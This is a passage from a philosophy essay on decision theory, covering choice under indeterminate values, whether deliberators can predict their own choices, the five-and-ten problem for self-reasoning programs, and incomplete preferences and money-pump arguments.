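If Alpha had a 50 per cent chance of surviving as Omega, he could average the columns. Investing would be worth 0 and refusing −40, so he should invest. Williams thinks Alpha can't do this when it is indeterminate whether he survives. He calls each acceptable way of making the matter precise a *sharpening*. A rule that Brian Weatherson named Caprice permits any act that is best on at least one sharpening, so Alpha may either invest or refuse. Williams adds a rule called Randomize, under which Alpha should choose at random, giving each act a chance that matches the share of sharpenings on which it is best.

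If Alpha applied these rules to each decision separately, he could lose money without gaining anything. Suppose he invests, and the broker then offers him half his money back to cancel the contract. If he is Omega, keeping the contract is worth 100 and cancelling it 5. If he isn't, keeping it is worth −100 and cancelling it −95. Cancelling is best on one sharpening, so Caprice seems to permit it. But if Alpha invests and then cancels, he ends up with 5 or −95, which in either case is 5 less than the 10 or −90 he would have had by refusing at the start.

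Williams solves this by keeping a record of the sharpenings that remain. Each act eliminates those on which it wasn't permissible. Alpha's first choice, to invest, is capricious, but it eliminates the sharpening on which he isn't Omega. On the one that remains, he should keep the contract, so that is his only acceptable option in the second choice.

Williams, in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, extends the theory to hard choices. Like Broome, he thinks it is indeterminate which option is better when values conflict. One of his examples is a person who can give a box of goods to an arts charity, where it would do 20 units of good for the arts, or to a homelessness charity, where it would relieve 25 units of suffering. If A is the weight of the arts and 1 − A the weight of relieving suffering, the scores are:

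Arts charity: 20 × A

Homelessness charity: 25 × (1 − A)

Suppose any value of A from 0.4 to 0.6 is acceptable. At 0.4, the arts charity scores 8 and the homelessness charity scores 15. At 0.6, they score 12 and 10. The scores are equal when A is about 0.56, so someone who gives the box to the arts charity rules out every weight below that. Suppose that next month she has another box, which would do 20 units of good at either charity. The arts charity scores higher whenever A is above 0.5, so she has to give it the second box too. If she had given the first box to the homelessness charity, the weights from 0.4 to 0.56 would still be acceptable, and she could give the second box to either charity.

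The same procedure protects Vera from a kind of exchange that Chang described. Without it, Vera could choose the practice over the university's £41,000 offer, then leave the practice for the original £40,000 post, ending up with a job she likes less than one she had turned down. With the procedure, she may choose the practice over the £41,000 post only on a ranking that puts the practice at least level with that post, and every such ranking puts the practice above the £40,000 post.

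Williams leaves open whether Vera's values have changed. The record may be mere bookkeeping, in which case she is as undecided as before but acts as if she had made up her mind. Or she may really judge that the practice is better, though without grounds. Only this second possibility, which Williams calls *mind-making* and is attracted to, would settle her standard.

A puzzle from the philosopher Adam Elga gives some support to mind-making. Suppose the broker offers Alpha a few dollars, worth 1 unit, to put off his decision for five minutes. He should agree, since he will have the same options later and slightly more money. But suppose he expects to choose at random, with equal probability of investing or refusing. If he is Omega, waiting is worth 56 (the average of 100 and 10, plus 1 for the money), and investing now is worth 100. If he isn't, waiting is worth −94 and refusing now is worth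 −90, so waiting isn't the best option in either case.

On the mind-making view, Alpha assumes that he will act rationally, and what is rational depends on the sharpening. After waiting, he will invest and get 101 if he is Omega, or refuse and get −89 if he isn't. Waiting is then best in both cases. But Williams has another solution, in which each sharpening supports a complete plan of action and Alpha's beliefs stay the same, so this doesn't prove that people make up their minds this way.

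Bales (2018) argues that Williams fails to explain when an option is worth choosing if it is indeterminate whether it is permissible. *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy* also rejects Williams's theory, and defends the view that no norms of rationality are essentially about how a person behaves over time. If that is right, Vera's choice of the practice yesterday can't by itself restrict what she does today. Mind-making gives Williams a partial reply, because Vera's present judgement that the practice is better would explain why she should stay. But she had no grounds for that judgement, so it is hard to see what would be wrong with giving it up.

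According to Williams, a neutral critic can't fault Vera's choice, because doing so would mean taking a side on an indeterminate question. But once Vera has made up her mind, she must think that a colleague who had the same offers and took the university post was wrong, and he must think the same of her. Since both used the same procedure, each has to regard it as unreliable, and this tempts them to reopen the question. Williams thinks this explains the angst people feel after a hard choice. It also seems a good reason for Vera to hold her new judgement less firmly than mind-making requires.

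The judgement is probably not Vera's own when she first makes it, since chance selected it. Williams does distinguish choosing at random from choosing to toss a coin. Someone who tosses a coin tries to stay neutral, so she eliminates no rankings and may still make a bad exchange later, whereas someone who makes the random choice herself takes a side and then has to keep to it. On this account, the new ranking becomes Vera's because she lives by it afterwards. Frankfurt's account of responsibility has the same weakness, since Vera could have lived by the ranking just as faithfully if the neuroscientist had made the capricious choice for her.

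An agent with a fixed higher-order rule could do everything that Williams describes. A programmer could give it a list of acceptable rankings, a random number generator and an instruction to delete the rankings that its acts rule out. The rule would never change, yet until the agent acted, its standard would rank neither the practice nor the university above the other. So a higher-order rule can determine how an agent settles a question without implying the answer, a possibility missing from the dilemma. But this rule leaves the answer open only by leaving it to chance. If Vera wants to settle which job is better because of something about the jobs, she still needs a consideration that favours one of them, and if she finds one, her reasons had not left the question open.

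## Whether a deliberator can know what she will choose

An agent whose standard of value already ranks her options may still not know which one she will choose. Many philosophers think she can deliberate only if she does not know this. But if she knows her own mind well enough, she seems able to work out her choice in advance, and then it is hard to see what is left for her to deliberate about.

### How a menu shrinks to one option

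Take the version of Vera whose ranking is complete, for whom the university post is worth 7 and holding out for the practice, with its uncertain merger, is worth 6. She might reason like this:

1. I am certain that I can either accept the university post or hold out for the practice.
2. I am certain of my utilities and of the odds of the merger, so I am certain that accepting is the rational choice.
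3. I am certain that I will choose rationally.
4. So I am certain that I will accept.
5. If I am certain that I won't do something, it isn't one of my options.
6. So accepting is my only option.

She began with two options and has reasoned her way down to one. *Decision Theory Without Luminosity* sets out the general form of the second step. Suppose an agent is certain of her degrees of belief, her utilities and her available acts, and of which acts are rational given any combination of these. If her degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, she must also be certain which of her own acts are rational. Real people often lack some of these certainties.

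The philosopher Frederic Schick came to the subject through Shackle, who thought that nobody could choose in a world whose history was like a book already written. In *Self-knowledge, uncertainty, and choice* (1988), Schick thinks that Shackle's radical remedies for such problems were a mistake. Judging by his later work on games, which Rabinowicz describes in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out SELF-Prediction?*, Schick would give up the certainty in the third step. Game theorists often assume that every player believes all the players to be rational, herself included. Schick argued that a player needs only to believe that the others are rational, that they believe the same of everyone else, and so on. She can work out what it would be rational for her to do without predicting that she will do it.

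Isaac Levi, who coined the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction", gives up more. He accepts the fifth step, because he thinks an act is an option for a person only if doing it is compatible with everything she is certain of. But if her predictions always reduced her options to the rational ones, the principles of rational choice would never rule anything out. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, calls this "death to any non trivial account of rational choice". He concludes that a deliberator should not assign any probability to her taking a particular option. Once Vera knows that accepting is the rational choice, the third step amounts to predicting that she will accept, so Levi must reject that step.

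In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek objects to several steps in the reasoning. Rational people needn't be certain that they are rational, since they may have misleading evidence about it. Even if Vera is certain that she will choose rationally, she may not yet know which choice that is. And someone who is certain that she will order red wine is still able to order white.

The last objection is right about abilities, since Vera could still hold out for the practice by making a phone call, however sure she is that she won't. Levi uses "option" in a narrower sense, which fits deliberation better than ability. If Vera is already certain that she will accept, she has little reason to keep asking herself whether to.

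### Two theses about predicting one's own choice

Rabinowicz separates two claims that the slogan could express. The weak thesis is that a person choosing among options does not assign any of them a probability of zero or one. The strong thesis is that she does not assign them any probabilities at all. If Vera thinks, while deliberating, that she is 70 per cent likely to accept the university post, this is consistent with the weak thesis but not with the strong one.

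Levi would adjust the weak thesis slightly, because something with probability zero can still be possible. If someone tossed a fair coin forever, the share of heads would approach one half with probability one, but it is logically possible that it would not. His version requires only that the deliberator regard each option as a serious possibility.

The main argument for the strong thesis concerns bets. If Vera considers 70p a fair price for a bet that pays £1 if it rains, her betting rate for rain is 0.7, and many theorists identify this rate with her probability. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued that nobody can have a betting rate for an act she is deliberating about. Suppose Vera has now been offered both jobs, and the university is worth £1,000 more to her than the practice. A bookmaker offers her a bet that costs £3,000 and pays £6,000 if she takes the practice. She would gain £3,000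 by winning, which is more than the £1,000 she would lose by taking the practice, so she should buy the bet and take that job. But if the bet costs £500 and pays £1,000, she would gain only £500, which is too little to make up for the worse job. The price is half the payout in both cases, yet she wants only the first bet. Her choice depends on the size of the gain rather than the odds, so she has no betting rate to identify with a probability.

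Rabinowicz points out that this assumes Vera is certain she will take the practice once she has bought the bet, since otherwise she might be wary of risking £3,000. Her certainty would have to come from confidence in her own rationality, and the weak thesis rules that out if she can work out what is rational. An argument for the strong thesis should not depend on denying the weak one.

Levi avoids this difficulty by treating the job and the bet as a single choice. Suppose the bookmaker now sells Vera a bet for £60 that pays £100 if she takes the university post. If we count the practice without a bet as zero, her four options are worth the following:

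| Combined option | Value to Vera |
|---|---|
| University with the bet | £1,000 + £100 − £60 = £1,040 |
| University without the bet | £1,000 |
| Practice with the bet | −£60 |
| Practice without the bet | £0 |

She should take the university post and buy the bet. At a price of £99 the combination would still be worth £1,001, and at £100 she would break even on the bet. She would therefore pay up to the full prize, so her betting rate is 1. If this is her probability, she is certain that she will take the university post, and by the weak thesis the practice is no longer an option. Levi concludes that she should have no such probabilities if both jobs are to remain options.

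Rabinowicz replies that a person can be willing to do two things together without being willing to do one of them alone. A motorist stuck behind a slow lorry may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but he won't accelerate if he has any doubt that he will change lanes. Likewise, if Vera has any doubt that she will take the university post, she would be foolish to pay £100 for a bet that can at best return the £100.

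Levi answers that this doubt doesn't arise in his example. Vera can choose the university and the bet together, and if she does, she gets both. To consider the bet on its own, she would have to treat her job as outside her control, and then she wouldn't be deliberating about the job.

Levi seems right about the combined choice. But the price Vera would pay in that case reflects her power to make the bet win, so it doesn't measure how confident she was beforehand, as both men accept. Levi concludes that probabilities for her own options are useless to her as a deliberator, while Rabinowicz concludes that bets are sometimes a poor way to measure probabilities. Hájek gives a good example of a bet that measures probability poorly. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would probably lie awake worrying about it,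 so the bet would make him lose the confidence it was supposed to measure.

Rabinowicz also describes an arrangement that would not interfere in this way. Vera agrees either to buy or to sell a bet that pays £100 if she takes the university post, and the other party decides which. Since she has no idea which side she will be on, the agreement gives her no new motive to take either job. If her probability of taking the post is 0.7 and the price is £70, she expects to break even on either side. At £60 she would expect to lose £10 if she had to sell. Someone who judges an agreement by its worse expected result would therefore accept only the price that matches her probability. Rabinowicz admits that this would rarely work in practice, because people nearly always have some inkling of which side they will be on. Still, the arrangement shows that a probability for one's own act can have some connection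 with betting.

### What the probabilities could be for

Spohn had a simpler argument, which Levi also accepts. A person chooses the act she likes best, however probable it is, so the probabilities she assigns to her acts play no part in her choice. James Joyce agrees that these probabilities should not count as reasons. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* quotes him calling it "always fallacious" to reason that one should do something because one is likely to do it. But he thinks this is no reason to ban the probabilities. An act's expected utility depends on how probable each outcome is given the act, not on how probable the act is. Vera's totals are 7 and 6 whether she thinks she is 10 or 90 per cent likely to accept.

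In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, Joyce (2007) argues that deliberating agents are free to believe what they want about their own actions. His point is that a person's beliefs about what she is about to do are closely tied to what causes her to do it, so this freedom is not permission for wishful thinking. Vera's friends may predict from her cautious past that she will accept the university post, but if she decides to hold out, she creates better evidence of what she will do than they have.

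Such probabilities may also be useful. Rabinowicz suggests that a person with many options can save time by giving less thought to those she is unlikely to take. The probabilities can also explain why some people go back and forth between options. In a well-known puzzle, a man can stay in one town or flee to another, and Death, who is good at predicting people's choices, is waiting in one of them. The more the man inclines towards fleeing, the more likely it becomes that Death is waiting in the other town, which gives him a reason to stay. But as he inclines towards staying, it becomes more likely that Death is waiting where he is, which gives him a reason to flee.

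Hájek adds that the strong thesis would affect much more than beliefs about one's own acts. Suppose he is deciding between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and is certain that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't assign a probability to going to Iraq, he can't assign one to his wife's worrying either. If he had assigned probabilities to the two holidays last week, he would have to give them up when he began deliberating, although he had learned nothing that counted against them.

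Part of the dispute is about words. According to *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price 2019), Joyce treats as a kind of belief what Frank Ramsey would have called an intention. The paper notes that Joyce also thinks a deliberating agent may ignore any evidence about what she is likely to do, which is much of what defenders of the strong thesis wanted.

That permission can be taken too far. Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, discusses a would-be marathon runner who has kept only about 30 per cent of her exercise resolutions. If she treated this figure like her odds in a lottery for places in the race, she would be treating her training as if it weren't up to her. But she would also be unwise to ignore the figure, since it is evidence that she may need help to keep training. Vavova concludes that deliberation complicates prediction but doesn't rule it out.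 This is more plausible than the strong thesis, and it is compatible with the weak one, because the runner isn't certain whether she will keep training.

### What a deliberator must believe about her choice

The weak thesis requires only that a deliberator be unsure what she will do. Richard Taylor thought she must also believe her choice is undetermined. He argued that to deliberate about an act, she must suppose it is up to her whether she does it, and that she can't suppose this if she thinks earlier conditions beyond her control will produce her choice. A determinist who deliberates would therefore contradict herself.

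Kapitan replies that a deliberator needs to presume only two things about each option: that she would take it if and only if she chose to, and that her beliefs imply neither that she will take it nor that she won't. A man in a room with one door may not know whether it will fly open at eleven or stay locked, but he can't deliberate about opening it then, because his choice would make no difference. Nadia, in an ice cream shop, would get chocolate if she chose it. But she dislikes the taste, it would give her a rash, and she believes these facts will cause her not to choose it, so she doesn't deliberate about it either.

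A determinist can presume both things. She believes that earlier causes have determined her choice, but she need not believe of any particular option that they have determined her to take it or to refuse it. In Kapitan's example, an astrologer tells Nadia that the stars have already ruled out one of the other 32 flavours, without saying which, and she believes it. On Taylor's view, she can't consistently deliberate about all of them. But she is still hungry, she knows she will get whatever she orders, and thinking about the flavours is her best way of getting one she will enjoy.

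Kapitan allows that people's intuitions about such cases may clash. His account describes what a deliberator has to presume and doesn't show that she is free. But unlike Taylor's, it explains how determinists can deliberate without contradicting themselves.

The same reasoning applies if we replace the stars with a utility function. Suppose Vera believes that her values and the facts already imply which job is better, but she hasn't worked out which. She then believes that one of the jobs is already ruled out, but she doesn't believe this about either job in particular. By Kapitan's test, both jobs are still open to her, although her standard is settled.

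### The five-and-ten problem

This problem is more awkward for a program that can read its own code. Suppose such a program knows the rules of its situation, can take either $5 or $10, and always prefers more money. It searches for a proof of how much it gets if it takes the $5 and if it takes the $10. If it finds a proof that gives a higher amount for taking the $5, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

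This can go wrong because, in standard logic, "if p, then q" is true whenever p is false. So anyone who can prove that the program won't take the $10 can also prove that if it takes the $10, it gets nothing, and that if it takes the $10, it gets a million dollars.

Now consider an absurd claim: if the program takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing. The program can reason about this claim as follows:

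1. Suppose I can prove the claim.
2. Then I will find a proof on which the $5 pays more, and I will take the $5.
3. I will then get $5, so the first half of the claim is true.
4. I won't take the $10, so the second half is true as well, because its "if" clause is false.
5. So if I can prove the claim, it is true.

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that if a formal system strong enough to reason about its own proofs can prove that a claim is true if it is provable, the system can prove the claim. The program can therefore prove the absurd claim, and if it searches for long enough, it will find a proof and take the $5. Everything it has proved is true, but it goes wrong by judging what would happen if it took the $10 from a statement that is true only because it won't.

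Being certain of her choice can also prevent Vera from calculating an expected utility. Her expected utility for holding out depends on the probability of the merger given that she holds out. The usual definition divides the probability that she holds out and the merger goes through by the probability that she holds out. If she is certain that she will accept, both probabilities are zero, so the ratio is undefined. Hájek would prefer to treat conditional probabilities as basic, so that they can exist even when the ratio is undefined.

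One remedy is to give the program a rule that researchers compare to playing chicken. Before comparing payoffs, the program searches for a proof that it will not take one of the actions, and if it finds one, it takes that action at once. Suppose it could still prove that taking the $10 pays nothing. It can also prove, from the rules of the situation, that taking the $10 pays $10. Together, these would prove that it won't take the $10. The program would respond by taking it, so it would have proved something false. It therefore can't prove that taking the $10 pays nothing, as long as its proof system proves only truths and it searches far enough.

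The remedy can fail if a bridge is dangerous only when the program crosses it because of this rule. A similar argument can then lead the program to prove that crossing is dangerous and stay where it is. McCarthy's machine avoided the original problem differently, by determining what a signal supplied from outside would bring about, regardless of what its own code implied.

The program prefers $10 to $5 with or without the new rule, so its values don't cause the trouble. The rule prevents the program from proving too early what it will do, which preserves epistemic openness while leaving the standard as settled as before.

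### An agent who knows herself completely

An agent with a settled standard can therefore have the openness these arguments require until she finishes calculating. When Vera has added up the rents and train fares, she may become certain that she will accept the university post. But that certainty results from her deliberation, so it can't have prevented her from deliberating.

Baker makes a similar distinction in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*. He thinks a person cannot rationally deliberate about an act if a brain scan or an infallible oracle has already made her certain that she will do it. Knowledge from experience is less of an obstacle. An author may know that he never finishes a paper without a deadline and still think about whether to finish this one, because this time might be different. Baker concludes that a perfectly rational, omniscient agent could not deliberate, since it would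 be certain of all its future acts. David Hunt had objected to earlier arguments of this kind on the grounds that believing you will do something is no reason to believe it is inevitable. Baker agrees that the point needs a separate argument, and tries to show that an omniscient, rational agent would have to reason like a fatalist.

If Vera had perfect self-knowledge and saw every consequence of her beliefs at once, she would get from the first of her six steps to the fourth immediately. Hájek quotes Robert Stalnaker's remark that deliberation is "unnecessary for the deductively omniscient". If she had the same powers but could not rank the two jobs, she could not get to the fourth step, because rationality would permit either. So if an agent has these powers and is certain of her own rationality, a standard that singles out one option leaves her with no uncertainty about what she will do.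 This is the closest these arguments come to supporting Buchanan.

Having an unsettled standard is only loosely connected to being unable to predict one's choice. If the two jobs tied, Vera could not infer her choice from her standard, even though it would be settled. If she could not rank them but knew herself perfectly, she would know what she does when she is torn, such as taking the first offer, and could predict her choice from that. Only chance, or some other cause she couldn't foresee, would keep her uncertain.

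There are also limits to how well an agent can predict itself. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* describes a machine that predicts people's behaviour and a man, Bob, who does the opposite of any prediction it shows him. Bob's procedure can be completely deterministic, but the machine still can't show him a correct prediction. If Bob made the predictions himself and still defied every one, he couldn't predict his own behaviour correctly either.

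Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, gives an example in which a person's preferences are as simple as the program's. Adam can take one box containing $10 or two boxes containing $10 each. A trustworthy stranger promises him another $100 if he acts irrationally. Taking one box looks irrational, so it should earn the bonus. But if Adam expects the bonus, taking one box is rational, and he won't get it. If he then tries taking both boxes as the irrational choice, expecting the bonus makes that choice rational too, and again he won't get it.

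Gaifman thinks Adam should leave the promise out of his deliberation and take the $20. He defends a general rule against this kind of circular reasoning, and argues that the rule implies Levi and Spohn's view about predicting one's own choices. This argument supports their view without relying on bets. But the rule restricts only the premises Adam may use, not his values, and he prefers more money to less throughout.

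Levi connects his thesis with unsettled values. Peter Hammond had argued that rational agents must rank all their options. His argument assumed that making a series of choices is equivalent to choosing a complete plan at the start. Levi denies this because he thinks a person's later choices are not yet options for her. If he is right, one argument for requiring a complete ranking fails, and Vera may be rational even though she can't rank the two jobs. It doesn't follow that she would no longer be choosing if she could rank them.

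An agent who saw everything at once would not deliberate, and Levi notes that people ordinarily call having only one option "no choice". On Drescher's account, such an agent could still choose, provided it took the university post because it had compared the two jobs. An agent that learned from an oracle what it was going to do, without comparing the jobs, would not be choosing even on his account, whether or not its values ranked them.

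## What a fully specified utility function leaves open

Two agents can behave identically even though only one of them compares its options. The same utility function then describes both, so to know whether an agent chooses, we have to ask what it means to "have" a utility function.

### What a representation theorem shows

Leonard Savage proved the best-known theorem connecting preferences with utilities under uncertainty. He treated an act as a list of its outcomes in each possible state of the world and proposed axioms for preferences among acts, including completeness and transitivity. If a person's preferences satisfy the axioms, there is a probability for each state and a utility for each outcome such that she always prefers the act with the higher expected utility.

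*There are no coherence theorems* carefully states that we can *represent* an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy the axioms. The theorem is about the pattern of the preferences and leaves open what produces them. McCarthy's two tic-tac-toe programs make the same moves, so the same utility function fits both, but the one that looks up its moves in a table contains no utilities.

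Economists who infer preferences from purchases accept this limit. In an example from Wang, a shopper buys three apples and four oranges when she could have afforded five apples and two oranges. Any function that gives the first bundle a higher number represents her preference, and these economists don't claim that it measures a sensation.

Many utility functions will usually fit a person's preferences equally well. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) have a program infer a person's utilities from 30 of her preferences. The inferred curve differs from the one that generated the data, but both imply the same preferences, so no number of further comparisons would reveal which was the original.

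Buchanan said that a utility function defined in advance leaves an agent nothing to decide. His argument therefore works only if the function, or something in the agent that corresponds to it, exists beforehand and guides what she does, rather than merely fitting her choices.

### Describing outcomes more finely

A function is easier to find if we may describe the outcomes as finely as we like. *Money-Pump Arguments* discusses an example from John Broome. A man would rather stay at home than visit Rome, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering. But if the choice is between mountaineering and staying at home, he goes mountaineering, because staying would be cowardly. No function over the three holidays fits these preferences, since home would need a higher number than Rome, Rome a higher number than mountaineering, and mountaineering a higher number than home. The problem disappears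 if we split staying at home into two outcomes:

| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| Home, when the alternative is Rome | 3 |
| Rome | 2 |
| Mountaineering | 1 |
| Home, when the alternative is mountaineering | 0 |

This seems a fair description of the man, but the same method works for almost any behaviour. Suppose Vera accepts the practice on Monday, turns it down on Tuesday and accepts it again on Wednesday. If we give a utility of 1 to whatever she did on each day and 0 to everything else, she maximises utility. A tossed coin does too if we score its results the same way.

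If having a function of this kind ruled out choice, nobody could ever choose, however torn they were. The claim is interesting only if it concerns functions whose outcomes we can describe before the agent acts, in terms of things the agent cares about. The function for Vera's three days doesn't qualify, because we can't write it down until Wednesday is over. *Money-Pump Arguments* sets a stricter limit by treating two outcomes as the same if rationality requires a person to be indifferent between them. Under this limit, the man may care about being a coward, but not merely about which holiday he turned down. Applying it requires a view about what people may reasonably care about, and we can't get that view from their behaviour alone.

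### What even a complete function does not fix

Suppose an agent does consult a complete utility function. Benavoli and colleagues describe an employee of an online shop whose customer says a product is faulty. She can refund him immediately, refuse, or ask him to send the product back for inspection, which costs €2. Suppose the product cost €20, an inspection always reveals the truth, and she cares only about the shop's money. Refunding an honest customer counts as 0, because the shop owes him the money. Refunding a liar loses €20, refusing an honest customer loses €60 of future business, and refusing a liar loses nothing.

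What she should do depends on how likely she thinks it is that the customer is lying. If she puts the chance at 5 per cent, an immediate refund has an expected cost of €1 and an inspection costs €2, so she should refund him. If she puts it at 30 per cent, the refund has an expected cost of €6, so she should ask for the product back and inspect it. At exactly 10 per cent, both options have an expected cost of €2, and her utility function doesn't determine which she should choose.

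The function also doesn't determine which options occur to her. If she never thinks of an inspection, then at 30 per cent she will give the refund, because its expected loss is €6 and the expected loss from refusing is €42. In the model that Benavoli and colleagues develop, a person would want a robot's help because it can suggest acts that she couldn't have found herself.

Finally, she has to stop thinking at some point. The customer may have made 200 earlier claims. After reading ten, she might still put the chance at 5 per cent, when an hour's reading would have raised her estimate to 30. She could account for her time in the calculation, but then she would have to decide how long to spend on that calculation. Benavoli and colleagues mention chess players who run short of time and make a random move.

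An observer who knew her utility function could therefore still fail to predict what she would do. Buchanan associated unpredictable decisions with utility functions that are not fully defined, but her decisions can be unpredictable even when the function is complete. None of these gaps affects how she ranks the outcomes. She prefers losing €2 to losing €6 whatever she believes and however long she thinks.

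### A set of utility functions

To represent a standard that really is unsettled, theorists often replace the single function with a set of them. The agent prefers A to B only if every function in the set gives A the higher number. Here are two functions for the version of Vera who can't rank the practice and the university:

| Job | Function 1 | Function 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | 8 | 5 |
| University at £41,000 | 5.1 | 8.1 |
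| University at £40,000 | 5 | 8 |

Both functions rank the £41,000 post above the £40,000 post, so she prefers the £41,000 post. They differ on how the practice compares with each post, so she has no preference between the practice and either one. The extra £1,000 makes the university post better, but not better than the practice, and no single function could represent that.

Each function in the set has to weigh everything Vera cares about. Using a separate function for each of her goals would be a mistake, as Wang shows with a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. The cake is tastier, so a function for taste would rank the options differently from a function for saving lives, but nobody finds this choice hard.

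A set of utility functions also doesn't determine which options the agent may take. Suppose Vera receives a fourth offer, a post split between a clinic and a laboratory, which scores 6 on both functions. One rule excludes a job only if some other job beats it on every function. No other job beats the split post on both, so this rule would let her take it. Caprice, the rule Williams uses, would exclude it because neither function ranks it first. Benavoli and colleagues describe both rules and find that each meets a minimal test of consistency.

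### Rankings that a person may adopt

The functions in the set could be interpreted in more than one way. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, interpret them as the preference rankings a person may permissibly have. On this interpretation, one thing is better than another if every permissible ranking puts it higher, which means people ought to prefer it. Two things are incommensurable if permissible rankings order them differently.

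They add that incommensurability comes in degrees. It is hard to say whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius. It is perhaps easier to favour Einstein over Chopin, easier again over Schumann, and quite easy over Salieri. They suggest measuring the degree by the proportion of permissible rankings that favour one side, perhaps counting a tie as half.

Vera's standard allowed five rankings. The practice is above the original university post in three of them, level with it in one and below it in one. Counting a tie as half, it scores 3.5 out of 5, or 0.7. Against the improved post, it is above in one, level in one and below in three, so it scores 0.3. On this measure, the extra £1,000 matters a good deal even though the jobs remain incommensurable.

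These numbers are based on counting the five rankings equally. Hájek and Rabinowicz also allow more reasonable rankings to count for more, but they choose the weights to fit the judgements people already make, so the weights can't help Vera judge.

If one option is above another in nearly all the permissible rankings, Hájek and Rabinowicz call it *almost better*. Someone who keeps choosing the almost better option can end up with something that every ranking puts below what she started with. Suppose the options are some people listening to Bach all their lives, more people listening to Strauss, still more listening to Kenny G, and a huge number listening to the local army band. On every permissible ranking, a larger audience can make up for slightly worse music, or for slightly worse muzak, but no audience is large enough to make up for the drop from music to muzak. One ranking places that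 drop at Strauss, another at Kenny G and the third at the army band. Each option in the series is then above the previous one in two of the three rankings, but the army band is below Bach in all three.

Hájek and Rabinowicz accept that their mathematics also fits the view that "better" is vague, with each ranking being one way of making it precise. They prefer their own interpretation because they think people may reasonably give different weights to the same considerations. On their interpretation, someone who has always preferred research to treating animals has a complete and permissible ranking. Her own standard is settled, although a different one would also have been permissible given the values involved.

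### The money-pump objection

Some decision theorists think incomplete preferences are irrational because they expose a person to exploitation. *Money-Pump Arguments* defines a money-pump argument as an attempt to show that people who violate some requirement would, in a possible situation, pay for something they could have kept for free, even though they knew what offers were coming.

Vera could exchange the £41,000 university post for the practice, and then the practice for the £40,000 post, losing £1,000 a year for nothing. Williams's procedure prevents these two exchanges.

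The exchange depends on the same insensitivity that showed the jobs to be unranked. *Money-Pump Arguments* points out that merely relabelling every tie in a complete set of preferences as a gap would not make a person easier to exploit. She becomes exploitable when a small loss, such as £1,000, still leaves the options unranked.

One reply is that Vera *may* make both exchanges but doesn't have to. Someone whose preferences form a circle is in a worse position, because her preferences can require her to pay when she faces a suitable series of offers. *Money-Pump Arguments* relies on the principle that preferences are irrational if they could force a person to violate a requirement of rationality, and Vera's incomplete preferences don't force her to do anything. A critic can answer that a rational person's preferences shouldn't even permit such a loss.

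Vera could also protect herself with a policy of keeping what she has unless she prefers what is on offer. She would then refuse both exchanges, but she would also miss some gains. If she held the £40,000 post and knew that she could exchange it for the practice and then the practice for the £41,000 post, she should make the first exchange even though it isn't an improvement. So she needs to look ahead, and also to remember what she has already turned down, as Williams's record of remaining rankings allows her to do.

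This use of the past conflicts with decision-tree separability, the assumption in many money-pump arguments that what is rational now depends only on what can still happen. *There are no coherence theorems* stresses that the conclusions of money-pump arguments aren't theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions. It argues that one assumption behind the argument for completeness is probably false.

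In *Advice for the Steady*, Thoma (2017) questions what we can conclude from the losses. Decision theorists usually judge a person's acts by her preferences among the available options. Thoma thinks we should judge those acts by the person's more basic desires, such as her desire for money, which may permit several different preference rankings. Being exploited is often irrational because it frustrates those desires, but a person can avoid it without having orderly preferences. For example, she can act against a preference at the crucial moment or change it for a while. Thoma concludes that the usual requirements, including completeness, bind only people who want their choice dispositions to be stable.

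These replies seem to show that a rational person can have incomplete preferences. But if she protects herself by keeping a record of her choices, each choice between unranked options may rule out some rankings, and after enough choices only one might remain. From then on she would behave as if she had a complete utility function. This is close to Buchanan's idea that people generate their utility functions by choosing. Buchanan also has a reason to hope that the objection fails. On his view choice requires incomplete preferences, so if rationality required complete ones, a perfectly rational person would never choose.

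### A settled standard that nobody knows yet

Suppose instead that one of the two functions in the table is Vera's, but she doesn't know which. She can then average them, weighting each by its probability. If she thinks they are equally likely, the practice and the £40,000 post tie at 6.5, and the extra £1,000 breaks the tie by raising the £41,000 post to 6.6. If she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the first function is hers, the practice scores 6.8, the £41,000 post 6.3 and the £40,000 post 6.2. Whatever the probabilities, she gets a complete ranking, provided that a point on one function is worth the same as a point on the other.

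The numbers in the table haven't changed. With a set of functions, the small improvement leaves the practice and the university unranked, but it can determine which ranks higher when there is uncertainty about which function is hers.

A month's trial in each job might show Vera which utility function was hers all along, but it wouldn't necessarily help if neither was. Wang points out that Sartre's student would probably still have found his choice hard if he had known exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare without him.

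Economists have studied how people behave when they don't know what they will want. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, Kreps (1979) considers people who first choose a set of options and later pick one from it. He assumes that people like a set at least as much as any part of it, and allows them to strictly prefer two sets combined to either one alone.

A woman booking a table for tomorrow may find herself in either of two moods, which are equally likely:

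| Dish | Light mood | Hungry mood |
|---|---|---|
| Salad | 8 | 2 |
| Steak | 4 | 8 |

A restaurant that serves only salad is worth 5 to her, and one that serves only steak is worth 6. A restaurant that serves both is worth 8, because she can order whichever dish suits her mood. If she knew she would be hungry, the steakhouse would also be worth 8, and she would gain nothing from having salad on the menu. Sugden's wish to keep Coke on the menu in case he wants one some day is the same kind of preference.

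Kreps's model offers an orthodox explanation of why Buchanan's student would want liberty. If he doesn't know what he will value in ten years, he has good reason to keep his options open. In the model, however, each of his possible future tastes is already a complete ranking of the options, and he only has to wait to find out which one he will have.

Kreps's result, like Savage's theorem, shows how we can describe such preferences, not what causes them. The woman may want both dishes on the menu because she can't rank them and hopes to think about it at the table. We couldn't tell from her booking alone whether her standard was unknown or unsettled.

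### The off-switch game

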